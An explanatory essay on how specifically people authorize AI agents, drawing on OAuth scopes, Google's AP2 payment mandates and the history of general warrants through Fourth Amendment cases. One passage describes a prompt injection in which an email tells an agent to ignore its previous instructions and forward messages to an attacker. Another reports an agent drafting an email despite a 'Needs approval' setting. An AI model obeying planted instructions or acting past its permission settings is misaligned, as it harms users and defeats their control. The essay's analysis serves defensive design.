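# How Specifically Must a Human Authorize What an AI Agent Does?

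## What it means to authorize an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which replies to a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a model that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and submits the expense. Then the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. To find the cap, Claude might ask whether it may open the expense policy on the company's shared drive, which the user didn't mention at the start. As in this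 example, agents often discover partway through a task what they need permission to do.

Each action is a tool call. The model writes a structured request, such as a search, an email or a payment, and the software around the model executes it and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover reading as well as writing. That seems right, since a search through a mailbox changes nothing but can still turn up things the user never meant to share. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

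A grant is the authority a person gives an agent, in any form, such as a sentence, a setting, a credential or a signed document. Even a small errand needs one. For example, a user might tell an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under $400 and file the receipt.

### Where the authority comes from

That sentence is one source of the agent's authority, and the product's settings are another. In Claude's apps, a user can choose, for each kind of action, whether Claude may always take it, must ask first, or may never take it. For example, a user can let Claude read the calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. An employer that supplies the agent can add its own settings and forbid things the user requests. The agent also holds credentials, which are the passwords, card numbers and access tokens that a service checks before carrying out a request.

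These sources can disagree, and the credential often allows the most. An agent filing an emailed receipt needs to read only one message. Google lists the permissions, or scopes, that an app can request for a Gmail account, and the widest lets the app "read, compose, send, and permanently delete" all of the user's mail. No listed scope limits an app to receipts or to mail from one airline. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that works, but for an agent that searches the mailbox on its own, the narrowest scope that includes message text covers every message. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also finds coarse scopes in Agent-to-Agent, a common protocol for communication between agents.

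Gmail's servers check the token but don't receive the sentence about Lisbon. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as email.send carries no information about the task, the recipient or the content of the message. Card payments have the same gap. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for them to get this information. Until such a system exists, the "under $400" limit holds only if the model follows it.

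Agents also don't always behave as their permission settings indicate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt, so in effect an instruction had overridden the setting. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that fell under a permission. In its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, new sessions did not inherit old permissions, but once users had given a session access to a folder, they could not revoke that access within the app. These products change quickly, so some of these findings may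 no longer hold.

Authority that an agent doesn't need for its task does no harm until the agent makes a mistake or someone else manipulates it. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads so that it follows their instructions instead of the user's. Anthropic's example is an email in which an attacker tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to the attacker. An agent searching a mailbox for an airline receipt may read such an email, and if its access token permits sending, it can forward the messages with the user's full authority. Anthropic trains its models to recognize such attacks and monitors for them, but acknowledges that its safeguards together don't guarantee protection. The token's permissions therefore matter even when the user asks for little and the model behaves well.

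### What a grant can specify

The request for the Lisbon flight settles less than it seems to.

| A grant can specify | In the request for the Lisbon flight |
|---|---|
| The kind of action | Book and file |
| The object | One flight to Lisbon and its receipt; no date, departure airport or fare class |
| The recipient | Open: which seller gets the money and the passport number, and where the receipt goes |
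| The amount | Under $400, perhaps with bags and the return leg, perhaps without |
| The duration | Open |
| The purpose | Open: a work trip and a holiday may call for different tickets |
| Who decides what is left unsaid | Open |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about the instruction "Handle my travel", which does not specify a spending limit, which airports are acceptable, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see identity documents. It proposes a separate layer of software that translates such a request into limits a machine can enforce: named resources, permitted operations, and caps on value and time.

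Some rows of the table translate more easily than others. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that limits on resources, such as which files an agent may open, are more tractable than limits on its actions, whose full range is hard to constrain. A grant can also carry conditions, such as applying only in one region or limiting how many times the agent may pass its authority to other agents. Purpose is harder to translate. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for stating a task's purpose in a form that a service could enforce. An airline's payment page, for example, cannot tell a work trip from a holiday.

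*Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that a user should know, before authorizing anything, which data the agent will see, how long access lasts, which actions it may take, and which of them need separate confirmation. The last item is important because few grants of authority foresee everything. If a grant doesn't specify which actions need confirmation, the agent decides by default.

### Particularity and breadth

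Particularity is how clearly a grant states what it permits. Breadth is how much the grant permits compared with what its task supports, and a grant that permits too much is overbroad. The two vary independently. "Delete every file in this account" is clear but far too broad for a tidying task. Gmail's widest scope is also about as clear as a permission can be, and it covers every message in the account. "Handle the receipt" is vague, since the agent might save the receipt, forward it to an accountant or claim it as an expense, but it is narrow because it concerns only one receipt.

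Anyone can judge an authorization's particularity from its wording alone, but judging its breadth requires knowledge of the task. For example, "delete every file in this account" has the right breadth for a person who is closing the account. An authorization can also specify one point exactly and leave others open. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The consumer has approved a budget, and the agent makes the remaining choices within it. The consumer may have to accept those choices, because retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

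The specificity of an instruction and the breadth of an agent's credentials are independent, but they can interact. A vague instruction leaves choices to the agent, and its credentials determine how far those choices can reach. "Handle the receipt" is harmless when the agent has access to little besides the receipt, but if it can also use the user's whole mailbox and credit card, it could end up disputing a charge or writing to the user's employer.

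Least privilege, a long-established principle of computer security, limits the breadth of a program's permissions to what its job requires. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes it Principle 1. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll script reads the same tables every month, so an administrator can list them. An agent picks its tools as it works and, as Surapani and colleagues observe, does not know in advance which tool or object a task will require. The easy workaround is to give the agent a broad credential at the start and leave it in place.

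### Three grants for the Lisbon flight

The user could give the agent everything it might conceivably need:

> Use my email account and my credit card. Book a flight to Lisbon for under $400 and file the receipt.

Giving an agent full access to a mailbox and a credit card to book a trip takes the user a minute, and the agent will rarely have to stop. But it exposes the whole mailbox, any other account whose password can be reset through it, and the card up to its credit limit. If the agent misreads a page and pays $1,400, the payment will probably go through. The access also has no end date, so it continues after the trip.

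Or the user could write a short list of permitted actions with limits:

> 1. Search for flights from Boston to Lisbon on 12 or 13 March.
> 2. Buy one economy ticket in my name, direct from one of these three airlines, for less than $400 including bags and fees. Use my debit card, once.
> 3. Give my passport number to that airline and to nobody else.
> 4. Open messages from that airline that arrive after the purchase, and save the receipt in the folder "Lisbon".
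> 5. Ask me about anything else. This permission ends on Friday at 6 p.m.

If something enforces the list, the most the user can lose is $400 and some privacy with one airline, plus the annoyance of a bad flight that the list permits, such as one with an eleven-hour layover. Writing the list takes several minutes of thought, much of it about decisions the user must make before seeing any fares. Some of those decisions will be wrong. A fourth airline may have a seat for $310, or the receipt may come from a payment company whose messages the agent isn't allowed to open. The agent then has to come back and ask.

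Software can already express the second item. Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 to address payment systems' assumption that a person is clicking "buy". Under AP2, a user can approve an "open mandate", a signed set of constraints, before the agent has found anything to buy. The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include the permitted sellers and cards, a range for the amount, a window of dates and, for repeated purchases, a frequency and a total budget. Without the budget, a cap of $400 on each payment would not prevent a second payment of $400. When the agent settles on a purchase, it signs a "closed mandate" for the exact sum, and ordinary code, without a language model, checks the closed mandate against the open one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The documentation's sample mandate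 names one merchant, caps the payment at $200 and expires after an hour.

The fourth item lacks this support because Gmail offers no permission scope limited to one sender's mail. It depends instead on the model following the instruction, or on extra software between the agent and the mailbox.

The remaining option is per-action approval, a design in which the agent stops and asks a person before each action:

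> Book a flight to Lisbon for under $400 and file the receipt. Ask me before every step.

Even a smooth booking might take ten tool calls: a search, a look at each of three fares, the passenger form, the payment, a search of the mailbox, the airline's message, the download and the save. The user has to stay near the screen to approve each one, and could have booked the flight alone in about the same time. Approving every call limits the agent to what the user has seen and agreed to, but only if the user reads the tenth request as carefully as the first, and attention tends to decline as requests accumulate. The user also can't tell from a request to search the mailbox what the messages contain, including any instructions a stranger has planted there.

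A user can combine limits set in advance with approval of specific actions. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes one of Google's scenarios for AP2, in which a traveler sets a budget, lets the agent coordinate flights and hotels, and then approves both bookings at once. The traveler reviews the purchase but not what the agent read beforehand, which is where a prompt injection would arrive.

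### The search warrant as a comparison

A search warrant is a written order from a judge or magistrate that permits officers to enter a place and look for particular things, which would otherwise be unlawful. It also protects the officers from liability for damages for carrying it out. In the United States, an officer applies with a sworn statement of facts, and the judge may issue the warrant only on probable cause, roughly a fair likelihood that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, in force since 1791, also requires the warrant to describe particularly the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized. A simple warrant might identify a house by its street address and a stolen laptop by its serial number.

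A user who goes to lunch while an AI agent books a flight is in much the same position as a judge who has issued a search warrant. The judge is not there when the officers carry out the search. They may find a second apartment, a locked box or a computer that several people share, and either the warrant covers what they may do or they decide for themselves. The history of warrants shows how people have decided how much discretion to leave to officers, and what happened when they left too much.

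The comparison to a warrant is loose in one way that affects how broad an authorization can be. A judge authorizes an intrusion on somebody else and first requires facts that justify it, and those facts limit the warrant's scope. A user who gives an agent access to an email account doesn't have to justify that to anyone, so only the task can limit the authorization, and often only the user knows what the task is.

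## General warrants and writs of assistance, 1761 to 1791

The American rule that a warrant must be specific came out of disputes over three kinds of document. In Boston, customs officers searched for smuggled goods under standing orders called writs of assistance. In London, the Earl of Halifax, one of the king's two secretaries of state, signed a warrant in November 1762 against John Entick, a writer for the newspaper *The Monitor*. In April 1763 he signed another against whoever had produced issue 45 of *The North Briton*, a paper that attacked the king's ministers. He considered both papers seditious libel, the crime of publishing attacks on the government.

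Opponents called all of these general warrants, meaning warrants that let the officer choose whom to search, where to search, or what to take, but they were general in different ways.

### What the documents permitted

The North Briton warrant named no suspects. *The Original Fourth Amendment* (Donohue, 2016) quotes its order "to make strict and diligent search for the authors, printers and publishers" of the paper, and to seize them along with their papers. The king's messengers, the officers who carried out such orders, had to identify those people themselves.

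Entick's warrant, printed in full in the Howell's State Trials report of *Entick v. Carrington*, was more precise. It named Entick and gave the numbers of the offending issues. But it ordered the messengers to bring him in "together with his books and papers", without limiting the seizure to papers about *The Monitor*. In the terms used earlier, the warrant was both particular and overbroad.

The Massachusetts writs named neither a house nor any goods. *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2* (Massachusetts Historical Society) describes them as general standing warrants. The holder, accompanied by a constable or other officer, could enter any house by day and search for smuggled goods without first going to a court. A writ stayed in force until six months after the death of the monarch in whose name the court had issued it, so its duration was unknown when it was issued.

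### The Boston argument of 1761

Parliament had begun with a narrower search power. Under an act of 1660, a search required someone to swear that particular goods had entered illegally, and it had to take place within a month of the supposed offense. A person harmed by false information could sue the informer. An act of 1662 then mentioned "writs of assistance" without making clear whether the same limits applied. The editors of Adams's papers conclude that Parliament's intention is now impossible to determine. In practice, England's revenue court, the Exchequer, was issuing general writs by the first half of the eighteenth century.

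George II died in October 1760, so the Massachusetts writs would soon lapse. Customs officers needed new ones, and a group of Boston merchants asked the colony's Superior Court for a hearing. The argument began on 24 February 1761, and John Adams, then a young lawyer, took notes.

Jeremiah Gridley argued for the Crown that the law was already settled. Parliament had allowed the Exchequer to issue general writs and had given colonial customs officers the same powers as English ones. In Massachusetts, the Superior Court had the Exchequer's powers. Gridley also said that constables who seized people's goods for unpaid taxes intruded on liberty more than the writs did, and that necessity justified both.

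James Otis, for the merchants, answered that a man who keeps the peace is "as secure in his House, as a Prince in his Castle". Otis accepted customs searches under a special writ, issued on oath, to search one house that somebody had good grounds to suspect. He argued that the statutes allowed only special writs, and that an act of Parliament authorizing general ones would be void because it would violate the constitution.

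Oxenbridge Thacher, the merchants' other lawyer, argued that customs officers were less accountable in Massachusetts than in England. The Exchequer's judges supervised English officers, and an officer who searched and found nothing had to pay damages even if the suspicion had been reasonable. In Massachusetts the writ was "not returnable", so officers did not have to bring it back to the court and report how they had used it. Thacher also argued that the Superior Court lacked many of the powers that the Exchequer used to control its officers.

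The editors add that before letting anyone use a writ, senior customs officials in England ordinarily demanded the same evidence a magistrate would have wanted. If so, much the same wording was less dangerous in London than in Boston, because supervision and liability limited officers in ways the writ did not. This seems to me the most useful point in the argument for anyone drafting a broad grant today.

 

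The court put off its decision while Chief Justice Thomas Hutchinson asked London how the Exchequer issued writs. He learned that a clerk made out general writs whenever the customs commissioners applied, without any sworn statement. After a second hearing in November 1761, the judges ruled unanimously for the Crown, and the first new writ went to an officer named Charles Paxton on 2 December.

Adams wrote in 1817 that American independence was born in that courtroom. The editors doubt this because Adams's later letters credited Otis with arguments that other people developed over the following decade. They think the wider resistance came after 1767, when Parliament confirmed that the high courts of all the colonies could issue writs and customs officers tried harder to get them.

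### The North Briton cases

On 30 April 1763 the messengers arrested John Wilkes, a member of Parliament and the main force behind *The North Briton*. The Court of Common Pleas freed him within a week, holding that the arrest violated his privilege as a member. But the same judges rejected his complaints about the warrant's wording. According to *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)*, they held that the warrant did not have to state the evidence against him or quote the libelous passages.

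Wilkes then brought a trespass suit in the Court of Common Pleas against Robert Wood, the official who had gone to the house during the search. The report of *Wilkes v Wood* records the evidence. Wilkes's butler testified that the messengers filled a sack with papers from the study, had a smith open four locked drawers, added their contents and Wilkes's pocketbook, and sealed the sack without making an inventory. During the search, a messenger arrived with new orders from Halifax to take all the manuscripts. When Wilkes's friends asked what authority kept them out of the house, a messenger could cite only a verbal order from Wood. Halifax admitted under cross-examination that he had made out the warrant on 26 April, three days before he received any information about who the author was.

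Chief Justice Charles Pratt, who became Lord Camden in 1765, told the jury that he had never met a more important point in his practice. He objected that the warrant named no offenders, that nobody had made an inventory, and that the messengers therefore had a "discretionary power" to search "wherever their suspicions may chance to fall". If a secretary of state could delegate such a power, it could reach every person in the kingdom. Pratt also told the jurors they could award damages to punish and deter as well as to compensate. The jurors took less than half an hour to award Wilkes £1,000 of the £5,000 he had claimed.

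Officials also used the same warrant against people who had much less to do with the paper. In *Huckle v Money*, a journeyman printer who had apparently played no part in printing No. 45 won £300. vLex's *Wilkes Cases* reports that Camden criticized the warrant at that trial, in July 1763, because it named no person and was not based on a sworn complaint.

Dryden Leach also sued the messengers, and his case went to trial in London on 10 December 1763, four days after Wilkes's. It reached the Court of King's Bench in 1765, where Lord Mansfield considered whether a warrant could leave the suspect unidentified. He said, according to *Money v. Leach* in The Founders' Constitution, "The magistrate ought to judge; and should give certain directions to the officer," using "certain" to mean definite. The other three judges agreed that the warrant was illegal.

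The court did not strictly have to decide that, though. According to a note in Howell's State Trials, the government's side conceded that the messengers had not followed the warrant, which covered only the paper's authors, printers and publishers. A witness at Wilkes's trial had sworn that another man's shop printed No. 45. The messengers had to guess whom the warrant covered, and the law protected them only if they guessed right. Mansfield also accepted that Parliament could authorize general warrants by statute, and gave writs of assistance as an example, so his reasoning did not help the Boston merchants.

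### Entick v Carrington

The warrant in Entick's case named him, so he could not make the easiest objection, that it named no one. Halifax also had some evidence this time, a signed statement from a publisher, Jonathan Scott, that Entick and others ran *The Monitor* and that Entick was to be paid £200 a year for it. On 11 November 1762 four messengers entered Entick's house through the open front door. They spent four hours searching rooms, a bureau, a writing desk and several drawers, read what they chose, and took away Entick and some of his papers.

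Entick sued for trespass. The jury found the facts, left the legal question to the judges, and set damages at £300 in case they ruled for him. Camden gave judgment for Entick in November 1765.

Camden held that a statute protecting constables and others who obeyed a magistrate's warrant did not cover secretaries of state or their messengers. Even if it had, the messengers would have lost its protection by disobeying their instructions twice. They went without the constable the warrant required, and they delivered the papers to Halifax's law clerk instead of to Halifax. Camden said that Halifax could not have an assistant examine the papers, because the trust was personal to him.

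The larger question was whether Halifax could order the seizure at all. The messengers' lawyers compared it with a search for stolen goods, which the law allowed. Camden replied that a search for stolen goods had safeguards. The owner had to swear that the goods were in a particular place, had to go along to identify them, and was liable for trespass if they were not there. The warrant against Entick required nobody to separate the incriminating papers from the rest. Camden remarked that because a messenger "cannot take more than all", he could hardly misbehave under it except by pilfering.

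This is almost the reverse of the complaint in Wilkes's case, which was that the messengers had too much discretion. Here, as Camden pointed out, the warrant left them none, because it covered every paper in the house. An instruction that requires no guesswork can still do as much damage as a vague one.

Camden found no statute or precedent that gave a secretary of state this power. He refused to invent safeguards to make it acceptable because he thought that was Parliament's job. British courts still use these cases, including in a 2021 ruling on computer hacking by the state.

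Camden may not have said all of this. The familiar text comes from the editor Francis Hargrave, who worked from a friend's copy and believed that Camden had burned the original. Two manuscript reports, one of them held by Lincoln's Inn, the London barristers' society, are closer in date to the decision. Neither contains the two most famous passages, one of which is "If it is law, it will be found in our books." A printed report earlier than Hargrave's has a similar sentence, so he probably didn't invent the idea. Burset and Arvind (2022), in *A New Report of Entick v. Carrington (1765)*, argue that a newly discovered manuscript is more reliable than the other reports and challenges common assumptions about what the case meant. The result of the case is not in doubt, but arguments that depend on Camden's exact words are weaker than they look. Hargrave's version also didn't appear until 1781,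 too late to have influenced the first American declarations of rights.

### The case for general warrants

The government had a serious argument from precedent. Secretaries of state had issued such warrants since at least the Revolution of 1688, as the jury in Entick's case found. Solicitor-General Norton told Wilkes's jury that the warrants could not have lasted so long if they were so contrary to the constitution. Camden and Mansfield both answered that the habits of one government office do not make law. Mansfield suspected that clerks had kept copying a form from an expired statute. Camden added that the booksellers who submitted to these searches had been too poor or too frightened to sue.

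The government also argued that such warrants were necessary because, even if they did harm in particular cases, it was worse to let people escape who were trying to raise a rebellion. Camden thought libel was an odd crime to use for this argument, because it is committed in public. An official could buy a copy as evidence, and the printer would usually name the author to save himself.

The argument that officials sometimes know too little to be specific is harder to dismiss. If they don't yet know who wrote a paper, they can't name the author in a warrant, but a general warrant lets them start at once. Halifax issued one three days after No. 45 came out. Customs officers could make a similar argument, since smugglers can move a cargo while an officer looks for a magistrate. People give AI agents broad access for much the same reason, since they often can't tell in advance what a task will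 need.

But not knowing at the start justifies a broad grant only until somebody finds out. By his own account, Halifax had information against Wilkes on 29 April, the day before the arrest. He could have signed a new warrant naming Wilkes. That would have taken very little time and removed the objection that the messengers were choosing their own suspect. It would not have narrowed the seizure of papers, which needed a separate limit.

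### Five different complaints

People who objected to "general warrants" were objecting to several things at once, and the documents did not all have the same faults.

| Complaint | North Briton warrant | Entick's warrant | Massachusetts writs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No named target | Named nobody | Named Entick, but covered all his papers | Named no house and no goods |
| No time limit | Tied to one investigation | Tied to one investigation | Ran until six months after the sovereign's death |
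| No sworn grounds | Made out before any information arrived | A statement about who wrote the paper, but not about what was in Entick's house | No sworn grounds for each search |
| No inventory | Messengers made none | Warrant required none | Officers did not report back to the court |
| Issuer without power | Secretary of state | Secretary of state | Disputed, but the court upheld its own power |

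Better drafting can address the first two complaints, and better procedure the next two. The last is different, because a person cannot gain authority over something by describing it precisely. For example, an employee might tell an agent exactly which message to open in a colleague's mailbox, but that instruction would not give the agent permission to open it.

Endicott argues in *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?* that the warrant in Entick's case failed because a secretary of state could not lawfully authorize the search and seizure of property on suspicion of seditious libel. The warrant named Entick, and on Endicott's reading generality was not the real problem.

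The judgment supports this well. Camden worried that the evils of a general seizure would follow even from a right to seize only some papers, which suggests that a shorter list would not have saved the warrant. Still, he discussed at length the fact that it allowed the seizure of everything, and he contrasted it with older press warrants that allowed the seizure of only the suspect publications. Endicott himself notes that the warrant was very general about Entick's belongings. I think the lack of power was enough to decide the case, and the breadth of the seizure shows why Camden was so unwilling to assume that the power existed.

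### From the House of Commons to the Fourth Amendment

The House of Commons condemned general warrants in libel cases in April 1766, after two failed attempts in the previous two years. It also declared the seizure of papers in those cases illegal. On 25 April it declared general warrants illegal in all cases, except where an act of Parliament provided for them.

That exception mattered a great deal in America because the writs of assistance were based on acts of Parliament, and a year later Parliament confirmed them for all the colonies. Colonists who wanted to end the writs needed a rule that would bind the legislature too.

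Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 stated that general warrants, which let officers search places without evidence of an offense or seize people not named in the warrant, "ought not to be granted". Massachusetts followed in 1780 with an article that Adams largely drafted. It declared a right to be secure from unreasonable searches and seizures, and required warrants to be supported by oath or affirmation and to include a "special designation of the persons or objects of search, arrest, or seizure".

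The Fourth Amendment has the same two parts. The first protects people, their homes, their papers and their belongings from unreasonable searches and seizures. The second, the warrant clause, requires probable cause, supported by "Oath or affirmation", and a particular description.

The clause directly addresses only two of the five complaints, those about targets and sworn grounds. It sets no time limit, requires no inventory and doesn't specify who may issue a warrant. It also doesn't define how much detail counts as "particularly", a question American courts have been working out ever since.

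### What the founders meant to forbid

Historians agree that the amendment bans general warrants but disagree about whether it also requires officers to get a warrant. Donohue, a participant in the dispute, describes it in detail.

Akhil Amar argued in 1994 that the Fourth Amendment requires searches to be reasonable but does not require warrants. He said the founders distrusted warrants because a warrant protected the officer from being sued, so they made warrants hard to get and left juries to judge other searches. He cited a 1789 customs act that let officers search ships without a warrant and authorized warrants for buildings without expressly requiring them. Donohue replied that the lack of a prohibition is not permission, and asked why the founders would have wanted warrants at all if lawsuits protected people so well.

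Thomas Davies, writing in 1999, thought the founders mainly feared giving discretion to minor officials. In his account, the common law already protected houses well enough, but a future legislature could undo that protection by legalizing general warrants. Davies noted that the Fourth Amendment's first draft was meant for the part of the Constitution that limits Congress. William Cuddihy considers this reading too narrow. In his view, the founders cared less about general warrants than about the broader rights those warrants violated, and they condemned general searches of houses under any kind of legal authority.

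Donohue argues that "unreasonable" meant contrary to the reason of the common law. On this reading, officers needed a specific warrant to enter a home against the owner's wishes, unless they were chasing a known felon.

The London cases can't settle this dispute, because in all of them the messengers had a warrant and the question was whether it was valid. They do fit parts of each account. Mansfield's insistence that the magistrate must judge resembles Davies's worry about minor officials, and the exception in the 1766 resolution shows that the danger from legislatures was real. Amar is right that juries awarded the plaintiffs their damages and that a valid warrant could have prevented those awards. The dispute also separates two questions that are easy to confuse when setting up an AI agent: which actions need a person's permission, and how specific that permission has to be.

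## How American courts test whether a warrant is specific enough

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the strictest American standard for how specific a warrant must be in *Marron v. United States* (1927). The Court wrote that a particular description prevents officers from seizing one thing under a warrant for another, and that, as to what they may take, "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant."

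The officers in that case nevertheless kept things their warrant did not describe. In October 1924, prohibition agents entered an illegal bar in San Francisco with a warrant for liquor and the articles used to make it. In a closet full of liquor they found a ledger of the bar's stock, receipts and expenses, including gifts to police officers. They took it and utility bills from beside the cash register. The Court held that the warrant did not authorize taking the ledger or the bills, but upheld the seizure because the agents had lawfully arrested the man in charge and could therefore search the bar for things he used to run it.

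The Court has since narrowed the power to search around an arrest, but officers still have authority that doesn't come from the warrant. Justia's *Particularity*, a commentary on the amendment, notes that police who are lawfully on the premises may seize evidence of crime in plain view even if the warrant doesn't mention it. The warrant's description therefore limits only the authority the warrant gives.

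Later courts have also read the requirement itself more loosely. According to NC Criminal Law's *Particularly Describing the Evidence to Be Seized under a Search Warrant* (2018), officers regularly ask for specific items plus a catch-all clause, such as "any and all other evidence connected to drug activity", and courts have generally allowed such clauses. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *U.S. v. Maxwell* that a warrant suffices if an officer who reads it with reasonable effort would find it particular enough. Michigan Courts' *Scope of Search Warrant*, a guide for judges, recommends looking for practical accuracy rather than technical precision. All of these standards leave officers some discretion, and the cases are mostly about how much to allow.

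### Two tests: particularity and breadth

In May 1990, police in California searched Dane Treiber's home under a warrant and found a methamphetamine laboratory. An officer had typed "See Attachment B" in the warrant's space for the items police could seize, but the copy in the court's file had no attachment. The federal appeals court for the western states had to decide what the warrant consisted of before judging whether it was specific enough.

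The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Towne* (1993) distinguishes a warrant's particularity from its breadth, quoting the court's own 1991 decision. Particularity requires the warrant to state clearly what the officers are looking for, while breadth concerns whether its scope stays within the probable cause that supports it. A federal trial court in California was still applying this test in *United States v. Keys* (2014).

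To check whether a warrant is too broad, a judge has to compare it with the sworn facts. In an example the Supreme Court has used, good reason to think a stolen lawnmower is in the garage does not justify searching an upstairs bedroom, however exactly the warrant describes the bedroom. The warrant for all of John Entick's papers was too broad in the same way.

Courts don't always distinguish between the terms. The Ninth Circuit itself called a warrant with no list of items "overbroad", although the obvious fault was that it described nothing. The label makes some sense, because a warrant that describes nothing also sets no limit and so exceeds whatever probable cause the officers had.

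Lawyers also use "overbreadth" for a separate First Amendment doctrine, about laws that forbid a substantial amount of protected speech along with the conduct they may properly forbid. A person can sometimes challenge such a law even if a narrower one could have punished what that person did. Overbreadth in a warrant concerns only the warrant and the evidence behind it, so a court can find it without questioning the law that the suspect may have broken.

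### Describing the place

Officers rarely have a floor plan when they apply for a warrant. In December 1922, a prohibition agent named Isidor Einstein watched a driver unload cases stenciled "whiskey" at a garage at 611 West 46th Street in Manhattan. A little over an hour later, he returned with a warrant for the garage at that address and any rooms connected with it. The building had four floors and two street numbers, and the agents found much of the liquor on the side numbered 609.

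In *Steele v. United States No. 1* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld the search and said that a warrant's description is sufficient if an officer can identify the intended place with reasonable effort. Nothing divided the two halves of the ground floor, and an elevator connected the garage to the rooms above, so the second street number did not mark a separate building, and listing every room would have added little.

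In 1982, Baltimore police obtained a warrant to search Lawrence McWebb and the "third floor apartment" at 2036 Park Avenue. The floor had two apartments, McWebb's and one where a man named Garrison lived. Officers found heroin, cash and drug equipment in Garrison's apartment before they realized their mistake and stopped searching it.

In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), the Supreme Court separated the validity of a warrant from the way officers carried it out. A court must judge the warrant by what the officers told the magistrate, or had a duty to find out and tell. Facts discovered later, including any drugs found in the search, do not change whether the warrant was valid. The officer who applied for the warrant had looked at the building, checked police records and asked the gas and electric company about the third floor, and the company told him that its only listing there was for McWebb.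 The Court thought these checks were enough to make the warrant valid, although it acknowledged that the building had seven apartments and that two of them might well have been on one floor.

The officers' duty changed with what they learned. If they had known, or had reason to know, before they went in that there were two apartments, they would have had to limit the search to McWebb's. Once they were on notice of the error, they had to leave Garrison's apartment, even if the warrant's wording seemed to cover it. The warrant's broad description was excusable in *Garrison* only because the officers did not know the floor had two apartments. The Court said the case would be quite different if police knew there were two apartments and suspected drug dealing on the floor, but didn't know which apartment to search.

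Three justices dissented in *Maryland v. Garrison*. Justice Blackmun argued that the warrant covered only McWebb's home, so the officers had searched Garrison's home without a warrant. He added that even if the case was about a mistake, the mistake was unreasonable. The justices disagreed partly about how much checking to require of officers in advance. The majority accepted inquiries that were sensible but incomplete, so Garrison suffered the consequences of an error he had no chance to prevent.

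### Whiskey, books and "similar" items

Steele also complained that "cases of whiskey" did not identify the cases Einstein had seen. The Supreme Court called the phrase "quite specific enough". The premises had no permit for liquor, so an agent who found a case of whiskey there needed to know nothing else about it. Describing a whole class of items can leave an officer very little discretion if everything in the class is illegal and easy to recognize.

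Searches for papers are different, as a case from Texas shows. On 27 December 1963, state officers searched the San Antonio home of John Stanford, who sold books by mail order. Texas law banned the Communist Party, and the warrant let the officers take "books, records, pamphlets, cards, receipts, lists, memoranda, pictures, recordings and other written instruments" about the party in Texas. In more than four hours, they collected about half the books in the house and filled 14 cartons with some 2,000 items. These included works by Karl Marx, Pope John XXIII and Hugo Black, who was then a justice of the Supreme Court, and Stanford's marriage certificate and insurance policies. The officers did not find the party records and membership lists they had told the judge about.

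The U.S. Supreme Court held that the warrant in *Stanford v. Texas* (1965) was a general warrant. It said that a warrant must describe the things to be seized with "the most scrupulous exactitude" when they are books and officers want them for the ideas they contain. The Court found the warrant invalid even though it assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Texas law was valid under the First Amendment and that the officers had probable cause.

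The warrant's list is long but not particular. It names nearly every form that writing can take, and the only real limit is the subject, so somebody has to read each item to decide whether it qualifies. Two state lawyers who had sworn to the facts behind the warrant took part in the search, and one of them supervised it. They presumably knew better than anyone what they were looking for, so the seizure of the marriage certificate is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

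The stricter standard does not cover every book or document. The Court noted that a stolen book or a ledger from an illegal business might be no different from other goods. It also declined to say whether equally general wording would have been acceptable for weapons, narcotics or whiskey. Justia's *First Amendment Bearing on Probable Cause and Particularity* explains that the Court has rejected a higher standard of probable cause for books and films. However, the judge and the drafter must take more care with such material. In *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), the Court also ruled against a seizure in which police took 11,000 copies of 280 publications as obscene. The magistrate who issued the warrant had not looked at any of them.

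A judge in New York tried to avoid the problem by going along on the search. In June 1976 a state police investigator bought two films from an adult bookstore and showed them to a town justice, who signed a warrant for other copies. The warrant also authorized the seizure of "the following items" that the justice would find to be illegal, but it listed none. The justice then went to the store with ten police officers and prosecutors. He watched 23 films for two or three minutes each and leafed through magazines for between ten seconds and a minute each. In nearly six hours, the party took 397 magazines and 431 reels of film. The police typed up the list that night, which lengthened the warrant from two pages to 16.

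New York argued that the town justice's presence ensured that nobody would seize anything without probable cause. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Lo-Ji Sales, Inc. v. New York* (1979). It held that the Fourth Amendment does not permit a warrant that officials complete during or after the search. The town justice had also stopped acting as a neutral judge and joined the search party, perhaps as its leader. When he ordered a magazine seized, he told the officers to take "similar" ones too and left them to decide what was similar. He later admitted he couldn't verify that the police inventory matched his orders.

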